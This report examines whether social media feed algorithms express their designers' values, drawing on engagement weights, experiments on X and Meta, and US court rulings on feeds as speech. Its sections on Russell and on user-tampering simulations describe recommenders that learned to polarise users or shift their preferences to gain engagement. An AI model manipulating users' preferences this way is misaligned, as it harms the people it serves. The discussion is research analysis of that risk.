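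Behaviour also can't determine the weights for a more general reason. A model can learn that a user likes 10% of the posts she sees and replies to 1%, but no quantity of records will show how many likes a reply is worth, because they only record what she did. The company can find the weights that best serve some further goal, such as bringing her back tomorrow, but then somebody has to choose that goal.

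Narayanan has a different worry about the link between choice and behaviour, which is that engineers have very little control over what their algorithms bring about, because users and the people who make posts keep adapting to them. If he is right, the premise should claim only that the feed would have been different if the designers had chosen differently. This weaker claim is enough to connect a feed with the goal its designers adopted, but not to connect the designers with everything the goal led to. For example, a company that gives replies more weight has not thereby taken a view on what people write in them.

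### Identical code, random weights and automated tests

Two designers could write identical code that counts a reply as much as ten likes, but for different reasons. One might believe that a democracy needs citizens who answer each other back, while the other might want to turn those citizens against each other. Any given user would see the same posts in the same order in both feeds.

The argument for encoding then has the same problem that the intention account had with identical programs that have different purposes. It seems better to say that both encode the designers' shared goal of getting more replies, just as two ballots for the same candidate record the same vote even if the voters had different reasons.

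The designers' reasons are likely to show up later. If most of the replies turn out to be insults, the democrat will lower the weight and the other designer will leave it alone. A series of revisions, together with some idea of what the designers knew at each point, is therefore better evidence of their held values than any single version. By Bier's account, X behaved like the democrat. But a company that didn't care about ragebait itself would have made the same change if it had noticed that ragebait was driving people off the app.

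Suppose a designer sets the weights for likes and replies with a random number generator that gives any value between 0 and 10 with equal probability, and launches the feed without looking at them. The feed still ranks posts, and it affects people just as much as if she had chosen the same weights carefully. With posts A and B from the earlier example, B comes first whenever the reply weight is more than 1.2 times the like weight, which happens in about 42% of draws. In either case, the order of the posts doesn't express anyone's opinion about likes and replies.

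This is a counterexample to the idea that any system which ranks outcomes must encode somebody's ranking of them, but a limited one. The designer still decided to count likes and replies and to leave out other things, such as how long people spend reading. She also decided that both weights should be positive. If she had drawn a weight for reports in the same way, reported posts would have risen up the feed, and most designers would have noticed and made that weight negative. Once she has seen what the weights do and chosen to keep them, they are hers in much the same way as weights she had picked on purpose.

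In the case closest to real practice, a company lets automated tests pick the weights. It shows different versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups of users, measures how many in each group keep coming back, and adopts the version that does best. Software can run the whole cycle, and Narayanan notes that platforms already automate some of it. If the process ends up counting one reply as much as ten likes, nobody at the company chose that number, and perhaps nobody could explain it.

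Here the argument for encoding still works if it starts from the objective rather than the weights. The objective somebody chose is retention, meaning that users keep coming back, and the weights are only the system's best estimate of how to achieve it. The company can therefore be said to have adopted the goal of retention, but the reply weight shouldn't be read as an opinion about replies.

People also decide how long each test runs, which can reverse the result. Facebook found that sending users more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year. Two companies with the same stated goal of keeping people on the app would therefore make different choices if one tested for two weeks and sent the notifications, while the other tested for a year and didn't. Most tests are short because a year is a long wait, and because so much else changes in that time that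 it's hard to tell which change mattered. These are sensible reasons, but a company in a hurry ends up with a feed suited to the short run without anyone having preferred it.

The mirror argument is stronger here because users influenced the weights by staying or leaving. But the company chose to measure their preferences that way, when it could have asked them whether they were glad they had stayed.

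### When many people settle the weights

Hundreds of people work on a real feed, although this report has so far described each feed as having one designer. Some of the people who shape a feed don't work for the company. Bier said "we" when he described the change to the reply predictor. In the interview that Slashdot excerpts, Keith Coleman said X's engineers would consider code submitted by outsiders, and he hoped for an algorithm that was "by the public". The judgements in Facebook's model of what was good for the world came from users who answered the survey.

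When many people shape an objective, the result may match nobody's values. Suppose three managers want a feed to weight replies at 0, 1 and 14, and they compromise on the average, 5. None of them thinks 5 is right, and the one who wanted 0 may think it shameful. They still adopted 5 together, and the company will defend it, test against it and train new staff to work with it.

For this reason the firm is usually the best candidate for the designer of a commercial feed. It has settled ways of deciding which changes to launch, and these keep moving the feed in the same direction after the people who set them up have left. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can believe, as a person can, that something is good. But a firm can certainly adopt a goal, and that is the part of the argument for encoding that is sound. If X accepts a stranger's code because it improves the metrics X cares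 about, the stranger's reasons for writing it hardly affect whose values the objective expresses.

A company's business model plausibly explains why its staff's own values leave so little trace. A company that relies on advertising will tend to drop any change that reduces use, whoever works there. Narayanan finds that the ranking algorithms of the major platforms are far more alike than different, and that the differences mostly come from the product, as when a video site counts viewing time. The people who run these companies differ a great deal in temperament and politics, so if they all arrive at nearly the same objective, their personal convictions probably didn't produce it. Some critics would go further and call the business model the true designer, but that can't be literally right, because a business model doesn't choose anything and the owners who chose it can change it.

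Feeds may also resemble each other because engineers at rival firms share a professional culture. Narayanan traces Facebook's deference to its algorithm partly to views common among technologists. In that case, the resemblance would reflect a value people hold, but one that belongs more to the profession than to any firm. Recommenders at organisations that don't depend on advertising could help separate the influence of culture from that of commercial pressure. Stray and colleagues mention news publishers that run recommenders without aiming to make money from them. If their engineers also optimise for clicks without a financial reason to, professional culture explains part of the resemblance.

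Neither explanation accounts for everything. Facebook's formula multiplied each post's score by how close the user was to the person who posted it. A pure engagement system would not need this, since the model could learn whose posts a user responds to. Narayanan reads it as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, giving up some short-term engagement in the hope of satisfying people more in the long run. X's boost for friends' posts looks like a similar decision, so people at both companies appear to have used what discretion they had.

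### Interests missing from the formula

Critics often judge a feed by what its objective leaves out. X's formula has no term for anyone except the viewer, but that doesn't show that X is indifferent to everyone else. Every formula leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is notable only if the designer had some reason to include what is missing. Even then, the designer may not care about the interest, may never have thought of it, or may have no way to measure it.

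Sometimes the record shows that a company could measure something its objective neglects. By Mick's account, X's December code gave zero weight to bookmarks and to a new prediction of whether a viewer finishes a video, though X can obviously count both. The zero for finishing a video probably means only that the feature isn't ready, and bookmarks may add little that X can't learn from other actions, so neither zero shows that X is indifferent. Facebook's experiment with posts that were bad for the world is more informative, because the company had thought of the interest, could measure it and knew what it would have to give up to serve it. If Facebook then launched a weaker version, as Narayanan says, it cared about the interest but would give up only so much for it.

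Harms to society are different, because the usual tests can miss them completely. Suppose a change makes people use the app 2% more, but also damages trust in elections so badly that everyone eventually uses the app 5% less in disgust. Users with the change and users without it live in the same country, so usage falls by 5% in both groups and the test still shows a 2% gain. Narayanan concludes that such harms are impossible to measure even in theory, because experiments on users assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. That is a little too strong, because a company could change the feed for whole cities or countries and compare them, though the results would take a long time and be rather noisy.

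A harm may be missing from the formula because there is no measure for it, but that doesn't justify ignoring it in the company's decisions. A manager who has no number for the damage can still refuse to launch something. Narayanan argues that platforms give disproportionate weight to quantitative evidence about each change. Counting only measured effects is a company's choice, and it most disadvantages the interests that are hardest to measure.

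It is also harder now than in 2015 for a platform to say that it leaves out political hostility because it has no practical way to score millions of posts for it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that social scientists have defined many of the relevant concepts precisely enough for a language model to apply them. In their example, the model follows instructions adapted from a survey scale to rate each post from 1 to 3 for its support of partisan violence, and a feed can then take the ratings into account. A platform that still leaves out political hostility in 2026 needs another reason, and there are respectable ones, such as not wanting to be the judge of political speech.

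Companies also pursue some aims outside the ranking formula, by removing posts or limiting their reach. Bernstein and colleagues count this moderation as one of the ways platforms already support societal values. Someone who examined only the weighted sum would miss X's filter for Brazil's election law, for instance.

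## Effects that nobody wrote into the objective

None of the weights X published in August 2026 refers to politics. X's feed could still favour one political side, because its model learns which posts get responses, and one side's posts may get more of them. Suppose political posts score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other posts on average. That difference would be hard to notice across all the candidate posts, but a feed shows only the highest-scoring ones. If scores follow a bell curve and 1% of the other posts are shown, about 1.7% of the political ones are, which makes a political post roughly two-thirds more likely to appear.

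Learning can even produce the opposite of what a company intended. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users until each had received one reminder. Luo, Yao and Zhang found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) that the campaign increased these users' late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

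Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because these users rarely saw any, there was little evidence that they wanted it. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system went on recommending related videos. Their explanation is an inference, since nobody can observe users' tastes directly, but the novelty of a single video would not easily explain an effect that lasted for weeks.

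The platform earned its money from use and set its ranking weights to suit its business goals, which the extra hours served. But those hours came at the expense of an aim it had just campaigned for in public, to stop keeping people awake, so it would be odd to say that the platform valued keeping them awake. Political effects are harder to attribute, because a company rarely announces any political aim for its feed.

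### X's feed and its users' opinions

The best evidence of political effects comes from an experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to use one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). They randomly assigned half to the algorithmic "For you" feed and the rest to the "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts each user followed, newest first. 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

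About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed already. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it, and one that switched it off for people who were used to it. The results were very different:

| Outcome at the end of the study | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
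| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

The points are percentage points. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

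The estimated effects of switching the algorithmic feed on come from only 1,206 people, and each result on its own is moderately strong evidence. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If the feed had no effect, a shift at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

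Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Among Democrats, conservative posts also made up a larger share of political posts in the algorithmic feed (9.3%) than in the chronological one (5.4%). If Democrats respond to these posts mainly in anger, the mirror argument has the same difficulty here as with ragebait.

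The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off doesn't unfollow those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these users had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

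This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same users, so they had to infer the lasting effect by comparing two different groups. The quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have differed in personality in ways the surveys missed.

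### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Earlier research had suggested that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinion. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet over three months their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

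The same project tried removing reshared posts and showing people less from like-minded sources, but those changes did not affect political attitudes either, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023). The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, concluded that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change people's politics.

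That conclusion was too broad. Moving people off the algorithmic feed tests only the effect of switching it off, and X's users didn't change their views when that happened either, so the two studies agree on this point. Facebook might still differ from X, which has more political content, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effect of switching the algorithm on still needs to be tested on other platforms. Meta also made 63 temporary changes to its news feed around the 2020 election to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, so the comparison group did not see Facebook's usual feed throughout the study.

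### Whether X intended the tilt

Random assignment makes it likely that the feed caused the change in opinions. But we can't tell from the experiment why the feed favoured conservative posts, because participants received X's whole system, including its model, weights and any special rules.

There are reasons to doubt that anyone designed the tilt. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, attributes the change in attitudes to engagement ranking. He argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X promotes posts that hold attention, and that these happened to be conservative in that place and period. The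 same method might favour the left in another country.

Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg is more suspicious. He said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, about X's January 2026 code release, that earlier versions had openly favoured Musk's posts and contained measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. He thinks any such bias in the new version is inside the trained model, and that Musk no longer has to ask programmers to put his views into the code because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

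Wiedemann interprets the code but doesn't report testing it, and a line that measures how Republican posts perform doesn't necessarily change their ranking. But his comparison weakens the case that the 2023 tilt was accidental, because the experiment ran while X used the older kind of system. Some of the measured tilt could have come from rules that people wrote, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those rules from the effects of what the model had learned.

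If all of it was learned, though, conservative activists would have benefited without anyone at X having to favour them. As with the two designers who wrote identical code for different reasons, we could not tell from the code whether X's owner welcomed that outcome or tolerated it for the sake of engagement. We would learn more from internal messages and from how X responded to a similar tilt in the other direction.

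X's staff almost certainly know about the study, which *Nature* published in February 2026. If the tilt remains, X is now choosing to keep it, even if nobody chose to create it. Removing it would also require a political judgement, because someone would have to decide what an untilted feed looks like. It might match each user's chronological feed, give the two parties equal space, or give them space in proportion to their votes, and these standards would produce quite different feeds.

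### Russell's predictable user

The X experiment found that a feed changed opinions, but it did not test whether doing so helped the algorithm meet its objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks does best by changing its users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He says the system learns to push users towards political extremes because people with extreme views are more predictable in what they click on. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

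Predictability does help a system optimized for clicks. Suppose one user clicks on 50% of football posts and 50% of cooking posts, while another clicks on 90% of football posts and 10% of cooking posts. If both saw equal numbers of each, they would click equally often. But a feed that has learned their habits can show the second user only football and get clicks on 90% of its posts, compared with 50% for the first user whatever it shows.

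Whether a system can exploit this depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts from her own political side. Ten posts from the other side would get only one click, but would annoy her enough to raise her click rate on her own side's posts to 65%. Over thirty posts, showing her only her own side would yield 12 clicks, while showing her ten posts from the other side and then twenty from her own would yield 14. A system that chooses each post only for that post's chance of a click will never show her the second sequence, because its first post has a 10% chance and one from her own side has a 40% chance.

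*Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to choose actions for their total reward over time, could find that route. X's published formula can't be used to plan it, because it scores a post only on the predicted responses to that post. But automated tests for retention could still select it without planning, if one version of the feed happens to harden users' habits.

Companies also have good reasons to optimize for longer-term results, as Facebook learned from its notifications. Doing so can create the incentive Russell describes, even if no designer wants to change anyone's opinions.

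### Two simulations of changing preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make Russell's argument precise with a causal diagram. A recommendation influences the user's opinions, her opinions influence her later clicks, and the clicks give the system its reward. They call *user tampering* learnable if influencing her opinions would raise the expected reward. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

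Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that offered each user thirty political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They assumed that articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles. They based this on an experiment in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

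With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, because it could not usefully change their opinions. It used the same strategy on simulated users that were not included in its training.

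The recommender learned to use polarisation, but the researchers had built the polarisation into the simulation. They acknowledge that the simulation is highly abstract and gives little indication of how tampering would appear on a real platform. The recommender also gained surprisingly little from polarising people, since a much cruder one, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system learned to polarise people even though a harmless method worked about as well. But people's behaviour is much noisier on a real platform, so a recommender might find it very hard to learn to exploit such a small advantage there.

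In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) ask how designers could detect such changes before releasing a recommender. Their model represents a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the item's value to that user, which it treats as engagement. The user's preferences then change in response to what they see.

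This allows them to judge the same recommendations by different preferences. They can ask what the items are worth to the user as she is now, and what they would have been worth to her as she was at the start. They also compare her with the person she would have become if the recommendations had been random, which serves as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. In their simulation, the totals were as follows:

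| Recommender | By the user's current preferences | By her original preferences | By her preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by recommending things its users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted one also shifted preferences, though less, so limiting a system to the next click does not make it harmless. Carroll and colleagues created the penalty by adding the two right-hand measures to the objective and giving all three equal weight. The penalised system got about 30% less engagement than the far-sighted one, a loss that a company might not consider small.

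An objective that counts only engagement ignores changes in what people like. A recommender that completely rewrote its users' preferences would score as highly as one that left them alone, provided engagement was the same. Carroll and colleagues think designers should decide explicitly how to value such changes. The equal weights in their own version are also a judgement, as is the assumption that preferences formed by random recommendations are safe. A person may be glad that a recommender introduced her to opera, even if she would once have hated it.

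Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the far-sighted system would earn more reward by changing people. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so the system was rewarded for moving users toward those preferences. Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations, and it cites surveys showing that users choose strategically what to watch or read.

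Neither simulation shows that any deployed system does what Russell describes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, and the later field experiments don't measure it either. On the Chinese platform, the system seems to have found a taste that users already had, although viewing records can't easily distinguish an existing taste from one the videos created. On X, opinions did change, but the researchers did not test whether people became easier to predict, and party loyalty and hostility to the other side stayed the same.

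To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that a platform's system recommends certain posts *because* of how they change people. They would need something like the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans define, between the real system and one trained as if recommendations had no effect on users. Only the platform could attempt this, using its own data and models. Russell has identified an incentive that a long-horizon system could plausibly have, but his claim that it has already transformed politics goes far beyond the current evidence.

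### When writing a priority into training makes it worse

When a system acquires effects that nobody wrote into its objective, designers can't always correct them by writing their priorities in. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model directly on its designers' priorities can make it serve those priorities less well.

Their main example is a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm is an inconvenience, but a missed case could kill the patient, so suppose that doctors consider a miss 99 times as bad. They should then act whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1%. One way to tell the model this is to multiply its training penalty by 99 whenever the patient really has pneumonia. The other is to train it with the ordinary penalty, so that it tries only to estimate the true probability, *q*, and to adjust its answer afterwards:

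adjusted estimate = 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

The adjustment turns a 1% chance of pneumonia into 50%, a 10% chance into 92% and a 50% chance into 99%. Acting on adjusted estimates above 50% is therefore the same as acting on real chances above 1%. In theory the two methods agree, because a model trained with the weighted penalty gets the lowest average penalty by producing these inflated estimates directly.

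The two penalties differ in how much the model gains by learning. Suppose a group of patients each appear to have a 30% chance of pneumonia, but their X-rays could show that half of them have a 10% chance and the other half 50%. Learning to tell the halves apart reduces the ordinary penalty on the group by about 17% but the weighted penalty by only about 11%. The weighted model would have given them all high estimates anyway, so better information changes its answers less. In the extreme case, where only missed pneumonia counts, the model can score perfectly by diagnosing everyone, so learning from the X-rays can't improve its score.

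Autor and colleagues trained each version of the model five times and judged both versions by the weighted penalty, where lower is better. The model trained with the 99-to-1 priority averaged 0.805. The model trained without it and adjusted afterwards averaged 0.749, about 7% lower, and its worst run beat the other model's best. The adjusted model's diagnoses were also more valuable by the doctors' own standard, scoring 0.309 against 0.292. For two other conditions, an enlarged heart and abnormal patches in the lungs, the two models' diagnoses were equally good on average, but the adjusted model still had the lower penalty.

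A model trained without the weights and left unadjusted did worse than the weighted one, so the priority did have to be applied at some stage. The experiments covered only image classification, and the explanation is less certain than the result. In Autor and colleagues' theory, weighting makes learning more valuable when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so it might help in some tasks.

An inspector who looked for the doctors' priorities in the training penalty would therefore pick the wrong model. The penalty includes the 99 only in the version that serves patients less well, while in the better version someone applies it after training. X's feed works more like the better version, because its formula applies the weights after the model has made its predictions. But X's weights are less separate from training than the 99 is, since they also affect the data for the next round. If the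 current weights keep posts a user would enjoy off her screen, the model may go on underestimating how much she would like them. The Chinese platform apparently underestimated celebrity videos in this way until it ran a campaign encouraging people to go to bed.

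## Whether a feed is its maker's speech: the dispute in American courts

American judges face a legal version of the question of whether a feed carries its maker's values. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects an editor's choice of articles as well as the articles themselves. If a feed expresses its maker's choices, a state needs a strong justification to change it; otherwise, the state can regulate it much as it regulates other products. Companies therefore argue that their feeds involve a great deal of human judgement, and states reply that the feeds only reflect users' own habits.

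### What the Supreme Court protected and what it set aside

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts. Texas barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and X, challenged both laws. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why Texas would probably lose if it applied its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

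Kagan relied on earlier cases about people who assemble other people's speech. Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a gay pride group. In both cases the government was forcing people to include a message they wanted to leave out of something they had compiled. Kagan thought the platforms were in the same position. Their written standards disfavour hate speech and misinformation about vaccines, for example, and in one quarter of 2021 Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech. She wrote that such choices rest on "a set of beliefs about which messages are appropriate".

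It made no difference that the platforms carry nearly everything people post, since the parade organisers had also let almost everyone in. It also didn't matter that nobody mistakes a stranger's video for YouTube's own opinion, because the selection as a whole is still YouTube's.

Kagan found those beliefs in content standards that people had written, not in an engagement formula. In footnote 5 of the opinion, she set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and so give people what they appear to want, whatever it is. The Court did not decide whether such feeds are protected, though lawyers often call the footnote an exception.

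Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about when the First Amendment might protect an algorithm's choices. She wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. The First Amendment protects that choice even if no person looks at the individual posts. She thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She was also unsure about a company that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful.

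Van de Poel and Kroes's definition of embodied value would make that last case fairly easy. The company set up the tool to keep the site civil, so the tool embodies civility if it succeeds. Barrett found the case hard because she was looking for a person who had made the judgement about each kind of message, which the definition doesn't require.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, complained that the majority had taken the companies' word for how their feeds work. He wrote that the companies had not disclosed what their algorithms prioritise and might not know themselves. He asked whether an AI system's decisions are as expressive as an editor's. He also thought a platform that leaves all curation to its users can hardly claim that the result expresses its own views.

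### The states against TikTok

Trial judges soon had to decide what to do with footnote 5. In October 2024 fourteen states sued TikTok for harming young users, mostly under consumer protection laws. TikTok asked the judges to dismiss the cases, arguing in part that its recommendations are speech. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by Zhao, a Harvard law student, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated such requests.

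Illinois says TikTok's "For You" feed induces excessive use and that TikTok misled people about how addictive it is. The Illinois judge wrote that the Supreme Court had "explicitly excluded the type of claim" the state was making, but this reads a lot into a footnote that left the matter open. A New York judge said the state was complaining about "the editorial choices of the user", not TikTok's. A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person could take the feed to reflect the user's choices rather than the creative expression of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

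These rulings don't decide whether the factual claims against TikTok are true. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start of a case, the judge assumes that the other side's factual claims are true and considers only whether they would support a lawsuit. Several judges also gave narrower reasons, that endless scrolling can harm a child whatever videos she sees and that the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that knowingly misleads its customers. A state could win on either ground without a court deciding whether ranking is speech.

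Zhao defends the judges who relied on the footnote, and sets out a test that he says courts and plaintiffs have been using. The test is whether the system ranks videos by features of the videos themselves or only by how people have interacted with them. A feature is anything that someone could learn from a video nobody had watched yet, such as its length, resolution or subject. Interaction history covers a video's likes, shares and comments, and whatever else its viewers have watched. Zhao also looks at the objective, because designers shape a recommender mainly through the data they give it and the quantity they set it to maximise.

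Illinois alleges that TikTok's system uses only interaction history and pursues only engagement. Zhao argues that if this is true, nobody at TikTok could have passed on a preference about videos, because the system has no information about what is in them.

A court could apply this test by asking engineers what data goes in, which is much easier than working out what kinds of content a neural network ranks highly. But the part about data can produce both false positives and false negatives. A recommender might use the subject of each video only to infer that a user likes cycling, which involves no opinion about cycling. And a company that disliked a political party could suppress the party's posts without using their content, by halving the score of every post whose likes came mainly from followers of the party's leaders.

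Asking about the objective would flag the second case, since the halving does nothing for engagement, but not the first. So the objective seems to be the more useful part of the test, and the data matters mostly as evidence of what people could have told the system to do.

### Whether any real feed fits the footnote

Several legal scholars think the footnote covers little or nothing, and Zhao answers three of their arguments.

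Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, writes that algorithms maximise engagement "because human beings programmed them to do so". He argues that the feed belongs to the people who build it because they are pursuing human goals. This is close to the argument that whoever chooses an objective encodes their values in it. Zhao replies that this reasoning would count too much as speech. If "this is relevant to you" is a message, the maker of a chronological feed could claim to send it too, and even sorting by date would be speech.

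Balkin is right that engagement is a human goal, and Zhao doesn't deny this in the reply. But people often pursue goals without saying anything. A supermarket puts sweets beside the till to sell more of them, and few people would call the arrangement of its shelves a statement. Balkin still needs to show how the goal of engagement becomes a message.

Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, gives an example that is harder for the states to answer. In the 1990s federal rules required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. The Supreme Court held that the rules interfered with the companies' editorial discretion, although it eventually upheld them as a way to preserve local television for households without cable. Cable companies chose channels partly by guessing what their customers wanted to watch. If such a guess is an editorial judgement when an executive makes it, the states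 have to explain why it stops being one when the executive hands the task to software.

Zhao gives two answers. The first is that an executive who picks a popular channel inevitably forms some view of its subject and quality, while a system trained only on interactions forms none. The second is that popularity was only the cable companies' reason for choosing a channel, whereas at TikTok "show relevant videos" is the whole instruction. Neither is decisive. The first depends on what TikTok's system actually uses. The second is doubtful because an executive who bought the channels with the best ratings without watching them would probably have counted as an editor too. Benjamin himself is open to some limit, and wrote in 2013 that courts might one day reasonably exclude "outputs that do not reflect human decisionmaking".

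Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier argue in the *Harvard Law Review* that because all platforms moderate, the number of algorithms that respond *solely* to users is "probably close to nil". X's feed would not qualify, since its code filters out spam and discounts posts by strangers.

Their point can support two different conclusions. One is that nearly every feed is fully protected, because nearly every feed contains some human judgement about content. The other is that judges should consider the parts of a feed separately, protecting the moderation and leaving the rest open to regulation. Zhao prefers the second, and a federal judge in California adopted it in August 2026.

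### California's law on feeds for minors

California passed its law, SB 976, in 2024. It bars platforms from giving users they know to be minors a feed based on information about those users, unless a parent consents. A parent who consents can also limit the child's time on the feed, which is set to one hour a day by default. From January 2027, platforms must assess whether their users are minors.

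NetChoice sued on behalf of its members and mostly lost. Writing for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express the platform's own message to those that reflect "users' revealed preferences" back to them. On this view, a feed has a stronger claim to be speech if its software mostly carries out editorial instructions that people have given it. Since the answer depends on how each feed works, each company had to sue for itself. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) objected that the judges had narrowed *Moody* without providing a workable test.

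The same judges blocked a California rule against showing minors how many likes a post has. Displaying that number is speech because it tells the user something, and the rule restricted what platforms could tell minors. The ranking that those likes help to produce may still not be speech.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta presented its lawsuit as a defence of its First Amendment rights. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026), Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the cases continue.

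Davila began by asking what the feeds are supposed to express. TikTok said its feed conveys that the videos fit its values and that users will find them informative or entertaining. YouTube said its feed conveys that the user will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching", and Meta said its feed conveys that its services reflect each user's interests. Davila reduced all three messages to "we think you will find this content interesting" and called a feed of this kind "merely a mirror".

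The companies pointed out that people had chosen to maximise engagement. Davila replied that this choice expresses nothing by itself. A company that says "we show you ____ because we think it will interest you" has left a blank, and in his view editorial judgement consists in filling it. People at Meta do this when they ban hate speech, but when Meta's system shows someone cat videos, that person's past behaviour determines what goes in the blank, and no one at Meta needs to have a view on the videos. He added that moderation has a "moral valence" that personalisation lacks, because a rule against hate speech implies that hate speech is bad.

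The privacy group EPIC (2025) had made a similar argument to the Ninth Circuit, saying that these systems respond to behaviour and not to a post's viewpoint, and that machine learning makes their decisions even less expressive.

Davila's point about cats is sound, but a user's behaviour alone cannot determine what a feed shows. Somebody has to decide how to weigh that behaviour, as X did when it boosted replies to friends' posts. Davila describes the formula that combines Meta's predictions into one score, but he does not discuss who sets its weights.

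He could accept all this and still rule the same way, because preferring replies between friends to replies between strangers is a decision about people's behaviour and implies no view on any topic they might discuss. His reasoning is fairly persuasive about what a feed expresses, but much less so about what causes the feed to be as it is. The word "mirror" suggests that it explains both.

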